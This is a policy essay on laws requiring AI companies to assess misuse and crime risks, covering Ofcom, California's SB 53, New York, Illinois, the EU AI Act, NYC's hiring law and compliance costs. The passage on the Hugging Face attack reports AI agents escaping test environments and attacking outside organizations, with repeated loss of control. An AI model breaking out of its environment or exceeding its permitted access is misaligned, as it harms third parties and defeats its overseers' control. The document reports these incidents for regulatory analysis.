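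The charity considers this approach too soft and thinks Ofcom has tacitly accepted most of the doubtful ratings. Private discussions can be sensible for a first attempt, and Snap's revision suggests they sometimes work. But they give other companies little reason to rate themselves honestly the first time. In April 2026 Ofcom formally requested more than 70 updated assessments from 30 companies, due by July 31.

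Better assessments may also take time to reduce harm. In October 2026 Ofcom reported no significant change in the share of children encountering harmful content during the first nine months of the Act's child-safety duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). Nine months is a short period, and the finding concerns children's exposure, not crime.

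#### AI chatbots

The UK's Online Safety Act covers an AI chatbot only if it fits one of the Act's existing categories. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't apply to a chatbot that interacts only with its user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. A chatbot that searches the web can therefore be covered when an equally capable one that doesn't search is not.

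This gap became embarrassing in early 2026, when Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualized images made with its chatbot, Grok, but couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. On February 16 the government promised to bring more chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026).

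Parliament provided the necessary power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which also allows authorized testing of image generators. On December 8, ministers began consulting on how to use the power. The consultation covers chatbots, AI agents, and image, video and audio generators, according to the UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Companies would have to assess and reduce the risk that their services produce illegal content, and would face the same maximum fines as other services. The consultation closes on January 26, 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) describes a proposed new category of AI services that Ofcom would regulate, with fraud among the risks.

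A duty limited to illegal content would work for the image generator, since a sexual image can itself be illegal, but it would miss much of what the voice cloner does. A recording of a young man asking his grandmother for money isn't illegal until someone uses it to deceive her. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the new power also covers the facilitation of priority offenses, so it is wide enough to deal with such recordings. For fraud, whether ministers use the power this way will matter more than how many chatbots they bring under it.

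Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects that chatbots will need tailored rules, and worries that these would complicate a law he already finds too prescriptive. He is probably right that tailoring is needed. Ofcom's risk profiles include many features, such as group messaging and lists of friends, that have little to do with chatbots. Ofcom would need new profiles for features such as voice cloning, long-term memory, and sending messages without a person's approval.

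Established online services already have to consider some risks of criminal misuse. Ofcom plans to check whether they assess the risks before adding relevant AI functions, according to Global Dating Insights' *Ofcom Online Safety Bulletin December 2025* (2025). For now, a dating site that adds a flirting assistant may have to assess more risks than a company that sells the same assistant as a separate app.

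### What would work for general-purpose AI

A defined list of offenses would be the easiest feature to adapt to AI. Ofcom condensed a long list of statutes into 18 kinds of crime that a company can work through. In the first round, companies often organized their assessments around their own terms of service and had little evidence on crimes those terms didn't mention. A federal law should therefore specify the kinds of crime to assess and require a separate rating for each. It should also set default ratings, as Ofcom does. For example, an image generator that can depict real people could start at high risk for sexual images, and its developer would have to justify a lower rating.

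Comparable incident data is harder to collect for AI systems. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal 2023, and drug regulators can look at overdoses, calls to poison centers and arrests. Even with such data, drug regulators took 19 years to schedule tramadol. The FBI has only just begun to label complaints that involve AI.

Congress could start building a better record by requiring companies that host AI systems to report accounts that appear to be committing listed crimes. Banks report suspicions without having to prove them, and the law protects them from lawsuits over those reports. Banks also file many weak reports to protect themselves, so an AI reporting rule should cover a few serious crimes and require enough detail to be useful. Nobody would be able to file such reports for open-weight models.

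Whether a regulator sees the evidence depends mostly on what Congress is willing to require and pay for. The FDA gets the data behind a company's conclusions before a drug goes on sale. Ofcom usually gets a written record afterward, and only from some companies. Katten notes that Ofcom's 104 records came from less than 0.1% of the roughly 100,000 services thought to be covered, although the regulator's staff had grown from 937 to 1,557 since 2019. An American regulator could reasonably follow the FDA's example for the few most capable models and Ofcom's for everyone else, as long as it checked some small companies at random.

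The drug regime depends most on the product having limited uses, and a general-purpose model has many. People abuse a pill mainly by taking it, so researchers can learn about its potential for abuse by asking experienced users how much they like it. A payment app only moves money. The large laboratory's agent can write to victims, search for their relatives and help hide the proceeds, and no single experiment covers all of these uses. Drug companies also spend years on their studies, while AI developers sometimes release several models in a few months.

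But the voice cloner and the image generator can each do only a limited range of things. A drug-style test, which would compare them with a known product and use testers skilled at the abuse, would suit them well and might take only days. For general-purpose models, it is more realistic to rate each crime separately, as Ofcom does, and run detailed tests only for the crimes where a first look suggests a serious problem.

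Even thorough testing of a bounded product wouldn't be enough, as the OxyContin case showed. The voice-cloning company's assessment should include its prices, its marketing and the number of customers it expects, and the company should have to reassess if it gets far more customers than that.

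## What assessment laws already in force have achieved

The effect of an assessment law also depends on what companies would have done without it. For the largest AI developers, that baseline is fairly high. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and most of the best-known laboratories had published theirs before any law required it.

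New York City's law on hiring software and federal environmental review have longer records than any AI safety law. Both show how organizations respond when a law makes them study the harm they might do, though neither deals with crime.

### What the AI safety laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Assembly's analysis called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a transparency report with each new model. They must also send a risk assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Mondaq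 explains that these assessments concern the company's internal use of its models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the law now closely follows California's but differs on incidents, disclosure of ownership, penalties and oversight. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation to $1 million, a tenth of the original amount, and set the maximum for each later violation at $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

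The most important difference between the RAISE Act and SB 53 may be oversight. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules. New York could therefore specify what an adequate assessment contains, which SB 53 leaves largely to the company.

Illinois went further on July 6, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law making it the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Like the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, the Illinois audit will check only whether a company follows its own standards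 (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce their "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model before selling it in Europe, and to use outside evaluators in many cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

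None of these laws would require the voice-cloning company to assess anything, and they require very little of the large laboratories on ordinary crime. The three states define catastrophic risk much as the FRONTIER Act does, so their definitions exclude a fraud that a swindler supervises himself. The European code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and "harmful manipulation", meaning deception or persuasion aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

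Of the risks named in the four laws, harmful manipulation is the closest to scams. An AI agent that deceives 40,000 pensioners might count as harmful manipulation, though the drafters were probably thinking more about elections than romance fraud. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but a company could decide that fraud, however common, isn't systemic.

### Compliance in 2026

The laws have changed what companies publish. Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 in December 2025, days before the law took effect. OpenAI published its own in May 2026, covering the same four risks as the European code. This is a sensible way to satisfy two governments at once, but it means that OpenAI's framework covers no crime that the code leaves out.

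It is much less clear that the companies have followed their own frameworks. In February, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. The group said OpenAI had released the model without the special safeguards that its older safety framework called for on models with a high hacking risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

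The more specific framework published in May committed OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three tiers for each of the four risks, with set precautions for each tier. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that by September the company had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

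OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older framework and rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level. But the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so Astra's report contained nothing like what OpenAI had promised on that risk in the new framework.

Both disputes illustrate how laws that hold companies to their own rules can reward vague ones. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Critics can check whether a company has kept a promise to use tiers, but they could almost never show that it had broken a promise to "consider risks appropriately." OpenAI had a defense in February because its framework was ambiguous, and it was more exposed in September under a clearer one. If California fined OpenAI over the missing tiers and did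 nothing about vaguer frameworks, the other laboratories' lawyers would advise them to keep theirs vague. A federal misuse law could avoid this by specifying what every framework must contain at a minimum.

Publication at least let a small nonprofit find the alleged breaches without a subpoena, by comparing two public documents. No state official appears to have noticed them first.

#### The Hugging Face attack

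OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation that month and subpoenaed the company in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16.

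In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The company has since told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his claim that the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

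The complaint's title page cites California's long-standing laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair-competition law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, so the state may still use SB 53 in the case. But California doesn't appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 alone, even after a nonprofit gave it a list of alleged violations. The figure of 80 incidents apparently came from the investigation rather than from the reports that SB 53 requires.

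Still, the lawsuit shows how a published assessment can matter even when nobody enforces the law that required it. Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested models in secure environments with close monitoring. If the voice-cloning company publishes that its monitoring catches 80% of swindlers and its own records show 30%, a prosecutor has a fairly simple case for deception. But companies may respond to that risk by publishing as little as the law allows.

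#### Europe's first investigations

The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a company with $30 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $900 million, compared with $3 million for three violations of SB 53.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, because Anthropic's Claude had also reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

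The Commission may not have the power to act, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies were testing models internally when the attacks happened. Officials could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of that research, but Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act extends that far. The first serious use of Europe's powers may therefore be decided by what the law covers, before anyone considers whether the companies' assessments were any good.

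All of these cases concern AI systems acting on their own. Nobody seems to have used an AI safety law in 2026 to question how well a developer had assessed the risks from criminal customers, so the year's record provides evidence about compliance but almost none about crime.

#### Scores for company reports

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers' openness since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives each company up to 100 points for the information it publishes. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025. Part of the drop came from harder questions and newly added companies, so the same firms did not necessarily become more secretive. Scores varied widely, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14.

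These scores came out just before SB 53 took effect, so they are a useful baseline. The companies were especially secretive about how people use their models after release and what effects that use has. A misuse assessment depends heavily on that information, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish it. A later edition of the index could therefore show better scores for risk assessments but no improvement on misuse.

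### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates for jobs or promotions with certain software to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the software favors people of one race or sex. The employer must post the results and tell applicants that it uses the software.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for employers' published audits and notices. The students acted as motivated job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and online profiles. Among 391 employers, the team found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

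The evidence doesn't show that about 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgment. It might therefore apply to only one of two employers that use the same product to rank applicants. An outsider can't see how much weight a hiring manager gives a score, so a missing audit could mean that the employer broke the law, decided it was exempt, or doesn't use such software. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

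Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some were surely right, but each employer had decided this for itself, usually with nobody in a position to dispute it, and deciding that the law did apply would have cost it money.

Employers also seem to have been selective about which audits they published. Auditors calculate an "impact ratio" by dividing the rate at which the software favors one group by the rate for the group it favors most. A ratio below 0.8 can attract attention from the federal agency that handles discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many products on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

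Their lawyers' advice not to publish may have been good, because the city's fine can't exceed $1,500 a day per violation, or about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. The law set no minimum ratio, so an employer with a bad result could lawfully keep using the software, but publishing that result would have given evidence to anyone who wanted to sue. The voice-cloning company would face the same choice if its assessment showed that the product fools most listeners, so Congress would have to make hiding a bad assessment more expensive than publishing it.

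One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City but still used it elsewhere. That change could have protected applicants from a biased product, or it could have let the employer avoid an audit of an unbiased one.

More audits appeared later. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected all the public audit reports they could find by early November 2024. They found 44, which is still few for a city with so many large employers.

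The city did little to check compliance. It waited for complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they finished their study. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 audit by the State Comptroller that partly explains why. When his auditors called the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't consulted the city's own technology office, and it agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

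The law failed in two largely unrelated ways. Employers could leave themselves out without telling anyone, and officials missed most of the likely problems even among employers that had come forward. Better reviewers wouldn't have helped with the first problem, because they would have had no files from the employers that stayed out.

A federal misuse law could avoid much of this by requiring companies that consider themselves exempt to say why. For example, if the law covered products that convincingly copy a real person's voice, a start-up selling "audio restoration" software with a cloning feature might think it was exempt. The law could require it to file a one-page statement of its reasons, with a penalty for a false one. Officials could check these statements, and a company that filed neither an assessment nor a statement would plainly be in violation. Few companies would find this burdensome,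 and a similar rule would have let Wright and colleagues determine whether most of the 373 missing audits reflected claimed exemptions or violations.

### Environmental review

Federal environmental review has run for more than fifty years and has much stronger enforcement. The government estimates that about 95% of federal actions fall into categories that agencies have already judged harmless, and that fewer than 1% require a full environmental impact statement.

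The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees the environmental review process, reviewed 1,276 full environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 and found that agencies took four and a half years on average to complete one. Final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages. The median was 447 pages, because a few very long statements raised the average.

The statements are that long partly because agencies fear lawsuits. The 1969 Act lets agencies approve a harmful project as long as they have studied it properly, so opponents sue over whatever the study left out, and agencies try to leave out as little as possible. Stanford researchers found that 28% of the large energy and transport projects whose statements agencies completed from 2010 to 2018 faced lawsuits. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors faster permits, examined appeals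 court decisions from 2013 to 2022 and found that agencies won about 80% of them. The average case ended more than four years after the agency had approved the project, so even opponents who lost could delay construction for years.

#### Whether it changed projects

After so long, there is less evidence than one would expect that the reviews improve projects. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, found that most agencies didn't routinely track how many reviews they did or what they cost, let alone the benefits.

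In one of the better studies, John Ruple and Mark Capone compared oil and gas projects in the Mountain West as companies first proposed them with the versions the government approved. Most of the environmental effects they measured were smaller in the approved versions. This is encouraging, but a company that expects officials to demand cuts may ask for more wells than it wants. Other laws, such as those protecting endangered species, could also have forced some of the changes.

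Assessment laws work partly by giving agencies a reason to avoid the full review. If an agency changes a project enough that its effects are no longer "significant", it can publish a short finding instead of a full statement. It might move a road away from a wetland and save several years. No one has a reliable count of the harm these changes have prevented, but the incentive is good, and an AI law could copy it. A voice-cloning company that adopted identity checks and proof of consent from the start could qualify for a short assessment, as long as someone verified that the checks worked.

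The forecasts are hard to judge afterward. In the 1980s a team led by Paul Culhane checked the predictions in 29 impact statements against what had happened, and many were too vague to test. An agency's forecast of "some increase in traffic" can't be proved wrong, and neither could a developer's forecast of "limited misuse", so a misuse law should require numbers or ranges that can later be compared with events.

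#### Changes since 2023

Congress tried to speed up environmental reviews in June 2023. It limited most full impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, and gave agencies two years to finish them. The page limit doesn't count appendices, so agencies can easily move what they cut there. Congress also let companies draft the documents for their own projects under an agency's supervision, which makes environmental review a little more like the self-assessment in the AI laws. Since July 2025, a company can pay 125% of the expected cost of a review to get a full statement within a year.

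The median review time had fallen below three years by 2024. Most of those reviews began before the 2023 law, so the law can't have caused much of the improvement.

In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the common regulations that had guided agencies since the 1970s. Agencies now rely on their own procedures.

The Supreme Court made a larger change in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves railways had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court rejected it, partly because the board hadn't fully examined the effects of extra drilling in the basin and extra refining far away. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It told judges to give agencies substantial deference about how much detail a study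 needs, and it held that the board didn't have to study the effects of separate projects that other people might build.

The ruling interprets the 1969 Act and doesn't bind Congress or govern a new AI law. But a misuse assessment is entirely about what other people will do with a product. If Congress borrowed the language of environmental review, a developer could argue that a scam call made with its voice cloner is a separate matter from the cloner itself, just as a distant refinery is separate from a railway. The statute would have to state plainly that developers must assess the crimes customers could commit with their products.

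The decision should also make it harder for opponents to win a case because of a missing detail. If agencies then write shorter statements and projects turn out no worse, that would be evidence that much of the old length was useless. Finding out will take years, since few reviews have both started and finished under the new rules.

### Coverage, outside checks and consequences

The best evidence on outside checks comes from a pollution law in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors often reported that a factory met the standard when it didn't. Esther Duflo and three colleagues persuaded the state's regulator to run an experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements.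 It later added bonuses for accuracy.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution, although the legal limits stayed the same. These results support Representative Trahan's plan to assign evaluators to AI developers, and they raise concern about Illinois, where companies will hire their own auditors from 2028.

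The Gujarat result may not carry over completely to AI assessments. The second team in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, but nobody can check a forecast of how many swindlers will buy a voice cloner that way. The lesson applies best to the parts of an assessment that an evaluator could repeat, such as the listening test or the attempt to get past the consent check. The experiment also introduced all the changes together, so it can't show whether assigned auditors would have been honest without the repeat measurements. Congress may not get the same result if it copies only the assignment of auditors.

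The evidence on coverage is weaker but still fairly convincing. New York City let employers decide whether the law applied to them, and few of them published audits. Wright and colleagues had no comparison city with a clearer rule, so they couldn't measure how many more audits such a rule would have produced. In the SB 53 disputes, by contrast, everyone agrees that OpenAI is covered, and the argument is about what it did. This clarity is a big advantage for a regulator, although SB 53 achieves it by leaving out nearly every company.

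Consequences are the hardest feature to study because they usually come with the other features. Environmental review has fairly clear coverage and outside critics, and courts can halt a project. It seems to change some projects, but it takes a very long time. New York City's Local Law 144 had vague coverage, a regulator that missed most of the likely problems, and small fines, and it had little observable effect. There are too few laws to compare to tell which of these differences mattered most. Still, the possibility of a fine seems to have little effect if nobody looks for violations, since the city could impose fines from the first day.

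No one has shown that an AI assessment law has prevented a crime. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect, and none of them is about common crimes. There also appears to be no public case of a developer holding back a model because SB 53 required it to.

Congress could design a misuse law to produce better evidence. There are too few frontier developers for an experiment, but there may be enough companies selling voice cloners and image generators. For the first two years, the regulator could assign evaluators to half of these companies by lottery and let the other half choose their own. It could then send a second team to retest products from both groups, as Gujarat's regulator did. Congress would then know whether assignment was worth extending before building the whole system around it.

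## Industry objections about cost and competition

Any assessment law costs companies time and money, and trade groups have objected to duties much lighter than a misuse assessment. They made some of their most specific complaints in October 2024, when the Commerce Department was taking comments on its proposal for quarterly reports about frontier models.

### What compliance would cost

Commerce estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, which the Federal Register notice described as "well-resourced technology companies". With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each. The trade group CCIA replied in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that this "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, said its members'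 experience also suggested that the estimate was too low. Neither group gave its own estimate or asked Commerce to drop the rule. Both said they supported its aims but wanted reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter.

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, tried to estimate the compliance burden by asking three chatbots to act as compliance officers. For the first year, Claude estimated 1,140 hours, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. Rinehart concludes that official estimates run low, but ChatGPT's was lower than Commerce's, and the chatbots have no experience of complying with such a rule. He has better evidence that agencies are often guessing. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 paperwork estimates in 2018, it found one that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

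The only dollar figure Rinehart gives for the Commerce rule comes from Peko Wan, the chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company, who thought it could cost each company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Even if she was right, the larger amount is about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every eleven minutes in the third quarter of 2026. It is also about 2% of the cost of training GPT-4, a 2023 model, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts at $41 million.

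A misuse duty would cost more than that, because the Commerce rule covered only tests that companies had already run. Participants in the biology trial spent more than 22,000 hours on it. At an assumed $50 an hour, their time would cost about $1.1 million, excluding the laboratory. The objection about cost is still weak for the largest developers, because even a company that only just qualifies as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act has spent an average of $333 million a year on AI development. One such trial a year would add about 0.3% to that spending.

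### Small firms

SIIA also warned that quarterly reports might burden "emerging start-ups", but this was unlikely under the Commerce rule. A training run large enough to trigger California's similar threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, according to *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and few young companies have that much to spend. California and New York also reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and neither law targets small developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it focuses on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

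A duty based on crime would cover the voice-cloning company, so the objection is much stronger in that case. The closest official cost estimate is for California's privacy rules, which require many businesses to assess the risks of handling personal data. Economists working for the state expected the first assessment to take 120 hours at an average wage of $56.40 an hour. Rinehart thinks many small companies would have to hire consultants at about $148 an hour, and two of the chatbots he used gave estimates of up to 580 hours. The table applies these figures to the voice-cloning company, assuming it has $3 million in yearly revenue, and to the start-up with the image generator.

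| Estimate for the first year | Cost | Share of voice cloner's revenue | Share of image start-up's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 hours by the company's own staff | $6,768 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 120 hours by consultants | $17,760 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 580 hours by consultants | $85,840 | 2.9% | 0.4% |

The economists expected later years to cost 15% to 30% as much. A misuse assessment would probably cost more than a privacy assessment of the same length, because a privacy assessment doesn't involve listening tests or people hired to pose as scammers.

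Estimates for Europe are higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites studies that put the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act at up to €400,000 for some systems, or as much as 17% of development costs. The paper argues that such costs tempt companies to meet the law's literal requirements while avoiding as much of its substance as they can. A small company that can't afford a proper assessment is likely to buy a template and fill it in.

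Governments can reduce the burden by narrowing a rule before they adopt it. The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its rules in May 2025, two months before its board approved them 5–0, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). In its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the agency estimates that the final package, which covers cybersecurity audits and automated decisions as well as risk assessments, will still cost a small business between $6,058 and $38,225 at first and $16,377 a year after that.

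The same document puts the total cost at $4.8 billion over ten years and the benefits at $282 billion, including a $111 billion reduction in cybercrime in 2037 alone. The FBI received reports of $20.9 billion in losses from across the United States in 2025. Victims don't report everything, and crime may grow, but it is hard to believe that privacy paperwork in one state will prevent more than five times that amount. Supporters of a misuse duty would do better to admit that nobody can estimate its benefits yet.

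Safeguards would cost the voice-cloning company much more than the assessment. In the earlier example, identity checks cost $200,000 a year, which is almost 7% of the company's revenue and could easily be its whole profit. The checks save victims far more than that, but the victims don't pay for them. A company that adopts the checks alone also loses customers to rivals without them. That disadvantage would mostly disappear if every voice cloner sold in the United States had to include the checks, so a common duty would help a careful small company on this point.

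Some of the industry's other complaints support covering small firms. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) calls computing power a poor measure of risk and asks for thresholds based on performance. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, has warned that computing thresholds could miss smaller models that pose real-world risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. Both are right, but a trigger that covered those models would also cover some of the companies the industry wants to protect.

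ITIF worries more specifically about open-source projects, which often have no clear owner to file a report. Congress could require whoever first publishes the weights to file, though this would burden groups of volunteers. Free testing by a government laboratory would help them more than an exemption, because nobody can withdraw their models once the weights are published.

### Speculative paperwork

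Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that the paperwork would be useless as well as expensive. In *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he grants that an assessment may be sensible for a bank that trains software to judge loan applications, because the bank knows what the software is for and the project is slow and costly anyway.

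He then imagines a dentist who tries a chatbot on some routine forms. Within a minute it has filled them in, redesigned the office's paperwork and proposed a new pricing system. Because the prices could affect some groups of patients more than others, a law like Colorado's would probably require the dentist to write an impact assessment stating how he intends to use the model. The dentist is supposed to write this before using the model, but he can't know how he will use it until he has tried it for a while. Ball expects larger businesses to respond by forbidding employees to experiment and sticking with outdated plans because any change would mean more forms.

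This is a good argument against making every dentist assess a chatbot, but it is less convincing against a misuse duty, which would fall on the company that built the model and had months to study it. That company would also work from a fixed list of crimes. The voice cloner is much closer to Ball's bank than to his dentist, because its function is well known.

General-purpose models are hard to assess, even for their developers. Many organizations that assess AI struggle to anticipate the risks of models with so many uses, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2025). Requiring test results for the few crimes where a model helps most would leave less room for speculation. For example, a reviewer would learn more from the number of times a model wrote a usable scam script than from a statement that it "could potentially facilitate fraud."

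Ball accepts some assessments of frontier models. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, his draft bill (Ball, 2025), would require developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years to publish their procedures for assessing catastrophic risks, including risks from misuse. The procedures would include suitable tests, such as whether a model helps with biological weapons "above public baselines". Ball therefore agrees that a developer can usefully ask what its model adds to what criminals already have, but his draft limits the question to disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cost more than $1 billion.

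BSA, a trade group for business software companies, favors the kind of assessment Ball dislikes most. Its *Impact Assessments* supports laws requiring both developers and deployers (the organizations that use a system) to assess high-risk systems, but not low-risk ones such as a tool that identifies fonts. A developer would describe the system's purpose, limits and training data, how it evaluated the system, and the "known, likely, and specific" high risks.

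BSA's position is closer to the Algorithmic Accountability Act than to a misuse assessment. Its list doesn't mention criminals, added harm or publication, so it would be wrong to count the group as a supporter of a misuse duty. The wording on risks would cover scam calls made with a voice cloner, because they are known and likely, but a developer could use it to ignore a fraud that nobody has tried yet. BSA's position still weakens the claim that the software industry regards mandatory assessment as unworkable.

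### Responsibility for the crime

Another objection is that the law should punish criminals and leave toolmakers alone. In the comments on one of his Hyperdimensional essays, Ball compares AI to computers, which employers did not have to assess before giving to employees. He would rather have the authorities pursue people once "they are suspected of committing crimes using AI."

He was mainly discussing discrimination by businesses, which can be located and sued. A voice scammer may be on another continent, using a stolen identity, and the grandmother's money is usually gone before the police open a file. Prosecution is still necessary, but it reaches too few scammers to be enough on its own. Under an assessment duty, the scammer would be just as guilty of the fraud, and the company would answer only for failing to examine its own product.

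Only the developer can do most of that examination before release, because nobody else has the model. Selbst argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that the process relies on expertise and information that only a project's creators have. He adds that this inevitably gives companies some discretion and makes the law depend on their willing cooperation. Outside testers can only reduce that dependence.

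Ball has objected to laws that put the burden of assessment on the businesses using a model. In Hyperdimensional's *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, he says most of these businesses are ill-equipped to judge how a language model will behave in all the ways they might use it. He meant this as an argument against assessments, but it supports asking the developer to do them equally well.

Developers shouldn't be responsible for every safeguard, however. SIIA told Commerce that many safeguards belong partly in the model and partly in the application built on it, and this is true of safeguards against most common crimes. The company that trains a speech model can make it refuse to imitate famous people, but only the company that sells the voice-cloning service can notice that one customer has cloned thirty strangers' voices within a few days. A law that held the model developer responsible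 for everything the cloning service's customers did would be unfair, and it would probably lead developers to stop supplying small businesses.

### Delay and Chinese models

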